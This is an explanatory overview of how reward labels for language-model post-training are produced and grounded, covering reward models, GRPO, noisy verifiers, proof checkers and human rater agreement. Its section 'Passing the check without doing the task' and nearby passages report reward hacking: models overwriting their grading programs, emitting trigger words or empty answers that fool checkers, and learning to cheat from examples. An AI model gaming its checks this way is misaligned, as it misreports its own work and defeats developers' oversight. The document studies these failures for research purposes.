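# Grounding AI training signals: ground-truth labels versus model-generated judgements

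## Where a training reward comes from and what makes it grounded

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and the resulting model continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows, gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, received the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It answered George W. Bush, then continued with executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

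This further training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three methods. In instruction fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. Preference fine-tuning shifts it towards answers that people like better, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards shifts it towards answers that pass an automatic check. The last two methods favour some outputs over others, so they need labels that record whether an output is right or is better than another. A label may come from an answer key, a person, another model or agreement among the trained model's own answers. The source matters because the training procedure cannot detect a wrong label on its own.

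### From a prompt to an update

Researchers call the model in training the policy. In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that gives each situation a probability distribution over actions. For a language model the situation is a prompt, and the action, in the usual set-up, is a whole completion. One round of training goes as follows. The trainer draws a prompt from a dataset, the policy samples several completions, a scoring procedure gives each completion a number (the reward), and an optimiser changes the policy's weights so that completions with high rewards become more likely. Lambert reduces the update to one line, here with $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the completion and $\theta$ for the weights:

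$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make the completion $y$ more probable. The factor $\Psi$ is a single number for how good $y$ was. A positive $\Psi$ raises the probability of $y$ and a negative one lowers it.

In many recipes $\Psi$ is the reward minus the average reward of the completions sampled for the same prompt. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses this rule with eight completions per prompt. If three of the eight get reward 1 and five get 0, the average is 0.375, so $\Psi$ is +0.625 for each of the three and −0.375 for each of the five. If all eight get the same reward, $\Psi$ is zero for every completion and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. If the labels are reversed, the calculation is the same, but the update makes wrong answers more likely.

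Most recipes also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions differ. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the copy. The penalty limits the damage a bad reward can do, but it applies to good changes as well as bad ones.

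### The reward model

A program can check the answer to a sum against the right one, but no such program exists for a short story or a summary, so developers have mostly relied on comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established this approach with InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods were later used for ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine completions of the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ completions yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons.

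Contractors cannot rank every output of a long training run, so the team trained a second model to predict their choices. This is the reward model: a language model whose final layer yields one number per completion in place of a distribution over words. The link between such numbers and the recorded choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same textbook, derives it step by step. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. With strengths written as exponentials of scores, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, this becomes

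$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

once the top and bottom of the fraction are divided by $e^{r_i}$. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores, or $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$ for short. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 2 about 0.88. Only the difference counts. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. (Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged 0.)

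Training then picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. For a pair in which the labeller chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen completion 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the rejected one 2 points higher, the loss is about 2.13, and the optimiser makes a larger correction. The formula includes the labeller's choice but has no term for whether that choice was right.

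Its form also rules out some patterns of preference. If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce the cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from this limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers fit the reward model to comparisons but use it to train a policy, and a model that fits the comparisons well may still produce a poor policy.

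### A label's route and its errors

Suppose a contract has a notice period of 60 days, and one of two summaries of it gives 30. For the correct figure to affect the policy, a labeller has to notice the error and record a choice that reflects it, and the reward model's score has to reflect that choice. The information can be lost at any of these stages.

A labeller may not see the evidence needed to check a fact. Someone who reads the summaries without the contract can judge how well they read, but not whether they are accurate. Labellers may also be told to put something else ahead of accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritise helpfulness when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The contractors also had to guess what the customer wanted, because they had not written most of the prompts themselves.

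The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another on which response was better in 72.6% of comparisons. This sets a minimum error rate, though the true rate may be higher because two labellers can make the same mistake. If each comparison has one right answer, then one of the two labellers is wrong in the 27.4% of cases where they differ, so the average labeller errs at least 13.7% of the time. Matters of taste have no single right answer, so the figure means little for them.

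The reward model adds its own errors. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. A reward model can also learn to reward features that were correlated with the preferred answers in the data, such as length.

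The labeller and the reward model make errors on whatever outputs they receive. In the last step, the policy produces the outputs itself, and each update moves it towards those that score well, for good reasons or bad. Random errors in the reward mostly slow learning, but consistent ones push the policy in a particular direction. If the reward model favours confident summaries, the policy will come to write confident summaries, whether the figure in them is 30 days or 60. Ouyang and colleagues included the divergence penalty to limit this effect, known as overoptimisation.

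### Grounding

A label is grounded if it would have been different had the fact been different, and if that link between fact and label does not depend on the judgement of the model being trained or a similar model.

The first part asks for dependence. For a yes-or-no label $L$ on a yes-or-no fact $F$, a rough measure is

$$g = P(L{=}1 \mid F \text{ set to } 1) - P(L{=}1 \mid F \text{ set to } 0)$$

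with everything else held fixed. A label that follows the fact perfectly has $g = 1$ and a coin toss has $g = 0$. This is a different quantity from accuracy. Imagine a grader who marks every answer correct, on a set where 90% of the answers are correct. The grader is right 90% of the time and $g$ is zero. A second grader checks each answer but slips on a quarter of them, in both directions alike. That grader is right only 75% of the time, and $g$ is 0.5. For training the second is far more useful. Under the update rule above, the first grader gives all eight completions the same reward and the policy learns nothing. The second gives correct completions an average lead of 0.5 over wrong ones, and over many prompts that lead adds up.

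The second part of the definition concerns the route from the fact to the label, and it excludes many labels that would qualify on dependence alone. For example, a capable model grades the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true. This label depends on the fact, because if the capital were Sydney, the model would have learned that from the web instead. But the policy learned from much the same web. Where that text is wrong, or where models of this kind tend to misread it, the grader and the policy are likely to make the same mistake, and the reward then reinforces the policy's error instead of correcting it.

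Both parts are matters of degree. A careful labeller's verdict follows the fact more closely than a hurried one's, and a test suite detects only the bugs its tests cover. The route can also be mixed. If a human labeller reads a chatbot's summary of a contract instead of the contract itself, the label depends partly on the model's output. An answer key is only as grounded as the work of whoever compiled it.

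### One solution, five labels

A shop sells a jacket for £80, raises the price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 20%. What does the jacket cost now? The right answer is £80, because adding 25% gives £100 and taking 20% off that gives £80. One sample from a policy subtracts 20% from 25% to get a 5% rise, adds 5% of £80, which is £4, and gives the answer as £84. Of the policy's seven other samples for the same prompt, five also end in £84 and two end in £80.

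An answer key lists £80, and a model's solution gives a different number. A short program compares the two numbers and labels the solution incorrect. A person who does the sum will also label it incorrect, but one who skims may not. Another model, given the question and the solution and asked for a verdict, will reach the same label if it does the sum properly.

The label can also come from the policy's own outputs. In the majority-vote method, every completion that matches the most common answer gets reward 1, and the others get 0. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) classes this as an intrinsic reward, meaning one that comes from the model's own outputs alone. Six of the eight samples give £84, so the wrong answer counts as correct. Subtracting the average reward of 0.75 gives each of the six wrong completions +0.25 in the update and each of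 the two right ones −0.75.

The fifth source is a search for coherent labels. It collects many solutions to many problems, tries different ways of marking them correct or incorrect, and keeps the most coherent set of marks. Coherence depends on logical consistency and on how well a pretrained model can predict each mark from the others. In the jacket problem, £84 and £80 cannot both be correct, but logic alone permits either, so the choice depends on the other marks. If the solutions marked correct elsewhere multiply successive percentages, £84 fits badly. However, a set that marks a hurried pupil's answers as correct might be just as coherent.

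In practice, we can test what would change each label by altering the solution or its surroundings and seeing whether the label changes. We can't vary the arithmetic itself, because its results could not have been different.

| Source | Label for the £84 solution | Correct the working so that it ends in £80 | Keep £84, write it up more persuasively | Policy's other samples move to £80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
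| Answer key | Incorrect | Becomes correct | No change | No change |
| Person | Incorrect, if the person does the sum | Becomes correct | May become correct | No change |
| Another model | Incorrect, if the model gets the sum right | Becomes correct | May become correct | No change |
| Majority vote | Correct | Becomes incorrect | No change | Becomes incorrect |
| Search for coherent labels | Depends on the other labels | Probably changes | May change | May change, if those samples are in the set |

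Under the majority vote, a solution loses its reward if its arithmetic is corrected. The vote does depend on the problem, since a different price or percentage would lead to different answers, but only through the policy's own calculation. The answer key has a different weakness, because it accepts a solution that reaches £80 through two mistakes that cancel out.

The person and the other model look alike in the table, but their mistakes have different sources. A tired person's slips have little to do with the policy's mistakes, whereas a model trained on similar text is more likely to add the percentages in the same problems where the policy adds them. If the grading model does the sum on a calculator, part of the process that produces the label no longer depends on the model, so the label is somewhat better grounded.

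### Which source can carry training alone

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that training on human judgement hits a ceiling, because a policy cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They want rewards from measured consequences, such as exam results or a resting heart rate. (Their definition of grounding differs from the one above: they count the report of someone who ate a cake as grounded, but not an expert's verdict on the recipe.) He et al. describe a pressure in the other direction, towards rewards that need no human labels. Such labels cost too much to scale, and reliable ones become hard to get at any price as models match or pass the experts in a field. This raises the question of which sources can support training on their own, and for how long.

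Over a short training run, rewards from a model's judgement can work about as well as rewards from an answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for 100 updates on mathematics problems and changed only the reward between runs. Before training, the model scored 72.2% on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. Random rewards added 0.65 points, which is within the noise. Rewards from the answer key raised the score to 76.9%, and rewards from a judge model that never saw the key raised it to 76.8%. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge, which has 26 billion parameters and was therefore grading a much weaker model. The judge also drew on some ground truth, because they had adjusted its confidence using 1,024 labelled answers. This adjustment didn't change how the judge ranked any two answers.

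The two rewards' results matched less closely on harder problems. Training only on 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed led to 74.1% with the judge's reward and 75.3% with the key's. That gap is too small to be sure of, but the judge's overconfidence on those problems is clearer. It gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, and 17% of them were.

Ungrounded rewards seem to do worse in longer training runs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which also takes its rewards from a model's judgements, training performed about as well as label-based training on checkable tasks, but under prolonged optimisation the policy's outputs came to fool the evaluator. Stopping early or mixing in a small number of ground-truth labels reduced the problem. He et al. found that performance rose and then fell with every intrinsic reward they tried.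 When it collapsed depended more on how well the model's confidence matched correctness at the start than on engineering choices.

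## Rewards checked against answers, tests and proofs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its labels from a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, runs code against tests or checks a proof. The developers of Tülu 3 introduced the name, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method popular in 2025. The labels are easy to produce once the key or the tests exist, and developers have widely assumed that a policy cannot easily game them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the errors these programs make and concludes that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and repeat it.

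### One group of samples

Many RLVR recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a DeepSeek algorithm that scores each completion against the others for the same prompt. Given a mathematics problem, the policy samples a group of completions, say 16. A program extracts the final answer from each one, usually from a box that the prompt has asked for, and compares it with the reference answer. A match earns reward 1 and anything else earns 0. GRPO then turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which takes the place of $\Psi$ in the update rule:

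$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The recipe in the previous section only subtracts the mean, but GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.43. Each correct completion gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 were correct, its advantage would be about +3.87, so GRPO reinforces rare successes strongly. One variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division, and another, DAPO, discards any group in which all the rewards are equal.

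The update itself has a brake. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, write out the quantity that GRPO maximises. Leaving aside the divergence penalty, it is the average over the group of

$$\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the policy drew the sample. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Once a token in a correct completion has become 1.2 times as likely as it was, the expression stops growing and the optimiser has no reason to push that token further.

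Every token in a completion shares the same advantage, so when two mistakes cancel out and produce a right answer, training reinforces both. In practice, Rahman and colleagues found that some models quickly reached their maximum training reward with correct answers that their intermediate steps did not support. These models improved less on new problems. When trained on eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct stopped gaining reward after 55 updates and improved by 10.8 points on MATH500, while Qwen2.5-1.5B kept gaining reward for 170 updates and improved by 32.1 points.

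### What random errors do to the signal

Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejects a correct one with probability $b$, and the policy is right with probability $p$. A completion earns a reward if it is correct and the checker accepts it, or if it is wrong and the checker accepts it anyway. The expected reward is therefore

$$(1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

With a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 20%, the expected reward is $0.05 + 0.75p$, where $p$ is the fraction of answers that are correct. The constant 0.05 disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. In a group with 4 correct answers out of 16, the average difference from the mean shrinks from +0.75 to +0.56 for correct answers and from −0.25 to −0.19 for incorrect ones, so both keep their sign and 75% of their size.

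The factor $1-a-b$, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the measure of dependence $g$ from the previous section, applied to a checker. Rad, Filom and colleagues analysed a simplified model of GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) and found that the sign of this factor determines how the share of wrong answers changes during training. If the factor is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise only changes how long that takes. If it is zero, their share does not drift in either direction, and if it is negative, they spread until they dominate.

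Gupta and Joshi point out that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the factor. For a checker that passes 80% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the effect is small when a quarter of the answers are correct. The signal keeps 0.76 of its clean size, compared with 0.75 without the division. On a hard problem that the policy solves only 2% of the time, the checker accepts 6.5% of completions, and three quarters of those are wrong. The noisy rewards then vary much more than clean ones would, so in a large group the signal drops to about 0.43 of its clean size. The average direction is still right because correct answers pass more often than wrong ones, but the policy needs many more samples to benefit from it.

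Experiments with artificial noise mostly fit the formula. In a study by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi report, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH500 even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.85%. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed, where the formula predicts only slower learning. False acceptances also do more damage than false rejections. When Rad and colleagues trained a code model at a Youden's index of 0.3, it scored 14.6 if most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 if most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without noise.

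A trainer who knows the verifier's false-positive rate $a$ and false-negative rate $b$ can correct for its errors on average by replacing each reward $r$ with $(r-a)/(1-a-b)$. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this correction and shows that standard GRPO cancels it. GRPO standardises the rewards within each group, which removes any shift or rescaling applied to all of them, so the correction has to bypass that step. The paper also derives a version that needs only the false-negative rate, estimated during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this version raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 31.6% to 33.7%.

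### Errors that the policy can find

All of this assumes that the checker's errors do not depend on how an answer is written. If they do, the expected update has an extra term, which Cai and colleagues write as a covariance between the error and the direction that makes the completion more likely. This term moves the policy towards whatever features trigger false acceptances.

A small example shows how. Suppose a checker accepts every completion that contains a certain phrase. On all other completions it rejects every wrong answer and 20% of the correct ones. The policy uses the phrase in a share $s$ of its completions, whether they are right or wrong. Its expected reward is

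$$R = s + 0.8\,p\,(1-s)$$

At the start $s$ is 5%, so the false-positive rate is 5% and the false-negative rate is 19%, almost the same as for the random checker above. With $p$ at 25%, the reward rises by $1-0.8p = 0.80$ per unit increase in $s$ and by $0.8(1-s) = 0.76$ per unit increase in $p$. The phrase is usually far easier to learn than the mathematics. As the policy uses the phrase more often, $1-s$ shrinks, and so does the extra reward for being correct. Once every completion contains the phrase, the false-positive rate is 100% and accuracy no longer affects the reward.

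In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on sums with several decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. They built faults into the checker and tracked both the faulty reward and the true one. Random errors slowed training but had little effect on the final result. A checker that rejected correct answers in a particular format also only delayed training, because the policy learned to avoid that format.

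False acceptances did more damage, and how much depended on the word that triggered them. When the checker accepted anything containing "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with the word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the trigger was "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code and make up the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. Gupta and Joshi relate the size of the drop to how often the policy initially used the trigger, multiplied by how much higher completions with the trigger scored. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

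A checker's error rate before training poorly predicted how training would turn out. In one comparison, training plateaued with a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the true value. It collapsed with a checker that accepted them more on one side than the other, even though that checker made fewer errors.

Not every false acceptance opens such a route. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied accidental faults in the tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. MBPP has about three tests per exercise, and a later project added roughly a hundred more. Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises for 400 steps, some with the original tests as the reward and some with the additional ones. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups finished 0.20 points apart on held-out exercises, and Zhang ruled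 out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

An audit of all 2,821 falsely accepted programs in that study found genuine bugs in nearly half. Their share did not grow during training, and the untrained model was already writing the same faulty programs. This is probably because each gap in the tests let through particular wrong programs for a particular exercise, so the policy had no general trick to learn. Zhang tested only small models and short training runs, and does not claim that the result holds beyond them.

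### How often real checkers err

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular ones on model answers to problems from four mathematics training sets. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct. But the checkers recognised only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder sets. They did worse on answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match. (The standard of correctness in this study was another model, GPT-4o, though its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.)

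Many rejections come from a checker's settings rather than from mathematical errors in the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Xin in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

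A language model can instead compare the answer with the reference, which helps when the same quantity has many written forms. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared a rule-based checker with 13 model-based ones on 168 cases, and in separate training runs found that a strong model-based checker mattered most for problems whose answers are hard to check. These models still depend on a grounded reference, but their own mistakes now enter the label. Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for several checkers, from which the strength of the remaining signal follows:

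| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | $1-a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, on MATH500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, on MATH500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, on calibration sets | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The last column assumes random errors, so it can hide a fault that the policy can exploit. Huang and colleagues found such a fault when they used a model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. With an off-the-shelf model, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose to 57.3%, from 55.0% with rules alone. They then fine-tuned the model to recognise more correct answers. It did so on a fixed test set, but using it in training gave a best score of only 55.6%. After about 450 iterations, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned checker, which accepted a single character such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish.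 The reward rose sharply while true accuracy fell.

In another run, Huang and colleagues used a checker that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They suggest that a misleading answer has more opportunity to influence a checker that writes out its reasoning. This result supports the idea, but one run is too little to establish it.

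Tests for code can accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. The clearest evidence comes from benchmarks, which are test sets rather than training data, but developers build many training checks in the same way. SWE-bench Verified uses software tests to judge models' repairs on 500 tasks based on real bug reports. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The rate for the whole set may be much lower because OpenAI selected difficult tasks, but about 16% of the set would be flawed even if every other task were sound. In another 2026 audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of the same type, were broken.

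The same tests can also be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Rajan in which a program searched for faulty repairs that passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried.

Answer keys for difficult problems have errors too. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. According to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, and the hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50.

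The effect of a wrong reference answer on training depends on the policy. If none of the policy's samples gives that answer, they all earn zero and the question has no effect on training. If the policy tends to make the same mistake, training reinforces it. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers generated by the model itself. Replacing 10% of them lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. Cai and colleagues' correction did not help, even with the true error rates, because it assumes that errors do not depend on the question.

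### What a proof checker certifies

Formal proofs seem to avoid these problems. In a language such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. Persuasive wording cannot affect the result, and a correct proof does not have to match a reference proof.

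But somebody has to translate the problem into Lean, and the kernel cannot check that the translation matches what the problem's author meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so $3-5$ equals 0 and $3-5+5$ equals 5. A translator who states the rule $a-b+b=a$ for natural numbers has written something false, and no policy can earn a reward for proving it. The opposite mistake is to give a theorem contradictory conditions, such as $x>2$ and $x<1$. Any conclusion then follows, so a proof of a few lines can earn full reward without addressing the intended problem.

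Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 findings, ranging from empty statements to unprovable ones, and confirmed 398 of them mechanically. Automatic translation also adds errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that turns a model's majority answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct.

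Training on formally checked proofs leaves each statement to be judged, rather than each proof. A person can check a statement once, and the kernel can then grade any number of attempted proofs. If a language model writes the statements and nobody checks them, whether the label applies to the original problem depends on how the model interpreted that problem, however rigorous the proof.

### Passing the check without doing the task

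Models have found many ways to pass a check without doing the intended work. In the simplest cases, the check covers only part of the task. Helff and colleagues gave models logic puzzles that asked for a general rule, but the checker tested only how the answer classified the examples. Models trained with this reward listed the classifications one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes this study and those in the next three paragraphs.

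Language models used as checkers can reward outputs that contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues found that phrases that merely introduce a line of reasoning could make a model accept an answer. When they used a susceptible model as the reward, 94.26% of the policy's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:". In experiments by Li, Wu and Liu, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the checker accepted.

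A model that can reach the test files on its computer can also learn to cheat by changing them. Wu and Tang trained models to write code in a setting where the models could overwrite the program that graded them. The models' early attempts to do this failed and they went back to ordinary solutions, but later attempts succeeded. By the end, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was cheating in 99.9% of its attempts at the problems and solving 1.2% of them. Khalifa and colleagues showed that a model can also learn to cheat from its training examples. Only 1.2% of the worked solutions they used involved cheating, but two of the six models trained on them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

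Larger commercial models do this less often, at least in tests. Thaman gave 13 frontier models tasks that involved using software tools and were graded by scripts. The share of attempts that exploited the grader ranged from 0% to 22.3% across models. Closing the loopholes cut the overall rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. Ordinary engineering, such as keeping the grader out of the model's reach, is therefore part of the remedy, but it only closes loopholes that someone has noticed.

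Occasional access to a perfect checker only partly corrects for a faulty one. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the true one on every tenth step, training that had plateaued was only delayed. Preventing collapse required the true checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept using the trigger. It is unclear how far these findings extend to the largest models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and few went beyond 32 billion parameters.

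### Tasks without a check

Verifiable rewards work best when a program can recognise a problem's single answer, or when running the result shows whether it works. Many questions have a definite answer that a program cannot reliably recognise. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers recognise only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions, because the answers include phrases and explanations as well as numbers. An alternative is to reward the policy for assigning a high probability to the reference answer after its own reasoning. In one set of comparisons with human labels, this method separated right from wrong answers better than either rules or a model did, but the rewards are still too low for correct answers worded differently from the reference.

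Other tasks have no reference answer. A letter of condolence or a lesson plan can be good in many ways. The quality of advice about an operation or a career may become clear only years later, and even then nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. In research, a program can check a calculation but not whether the question was worth asking.

A program can often check one part of such a task. For the contract summary in the previous section, it could look for the 60-day notice period. A policy trained on that check alone could earn full reward by copying out every number in the contract. To reward a summary for being accurate, complete and easy to read, a trainer needs a person or a model to read it.

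## Human judgements as labels

To produce a human preference label, one person reads a prompt and two answers and chooses the better one, following written instructions. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) asked contractors to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Before seeing the post, the contractors wrote down what they understood from each summary. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better. Most comparisons went to a single contractor, so the label usually records one person's opinion at one moment.

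The instructions given to labellers affect their judgements. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers say they told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", and they think this made their models somewhat more honest. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because answering it meant speculating about how people would use the output.

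Some of these opinions are weakly held. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer the participant had rejected and presented it as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. Real labelling systems don't swap choices, and the first choice may still have been sound. But a label is weak evidence of a lasting preference if the person who gave it will defend the opposite choice a minute later.

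### A fact, a majority or one user

Suppose a rater prefers one of the two contract summaries from the first section. A developer could take this as evidence that the summary gives the right notice period, that most readers would prefer it, or that it is what this customer wanted. These may not all be true. Most readers may prefer the summary with the wrong notice period because it is better written, and the customer may only want to know whether the contract renews automatically.

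The notice period is a fact about the contract, so a rater's choice is good evidence only if the rater checked. Polling a sample of people directly measures what most people prefer, although the sample can be unrepresentative and the wording can tilt the answers. The closest thing to ground truth about what one customer wants is that customer's own response. A contractor's choice is a guess at that response, and such guesses can be poor. In a small pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, three annotators tried to predict the original participants' judgements in seven conversations. Their accuracy on pairs of responses ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 72%.

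Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers should decide what their raters are for before deciding how to choose and check them. Raters may provide evidence about facts or a community's views, stand in for the developers, who can then overrule them, or act as a representative group with some authority over how the system behaves. Agreement between raters is a sensible check when they are all trying to find the same fact or copy the developers' view, but when they are polled to learn a community's views, their disagreement is part of the result.

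Training tends to erase that disagreement. If 60% of readers prefer summary A to summary B, a reward model fitted to all their choices gives A a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, which represents the split correctly. The policy that maximises this reward minus the divergence penalty multiplies the original odds of A against B by

$$e^{0.41/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Stiennon and colleagues used, a fully trained policy that began with even odds would write A about 3,300 times as often as B. Taking a majority vote before training discards the split between raters even earlier. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for publishing each rater's choices separately, partly because training on combined labels rewards decisive answers as much when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Even a perfect poll of raters would leave individual users poorly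 served. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality could not suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

### How often raters agree

The table below gives the share of comparisons in which two people chose the same answer. Random choices would agree half the time. The earliest figure is from a study by Ziegler and colleagues, reviewed in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023). *Safe RLHF* (2023) compares asking for one overall preference with asking about helpfulness and safety separately. *TaP* (2025) is about generating preference data automatically, and *PADMÉ* (2026) is about testing the models that grade AI agents.

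| Work | Who compared the same outputs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with one another | 60% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Contractors with one another | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors who had labelled no training data | 77.3% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% |
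| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, one overall preference | 61.65% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.00% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, safety only | 66.53% |
| *TaP* | Annotators with one another | Nearly 80% |
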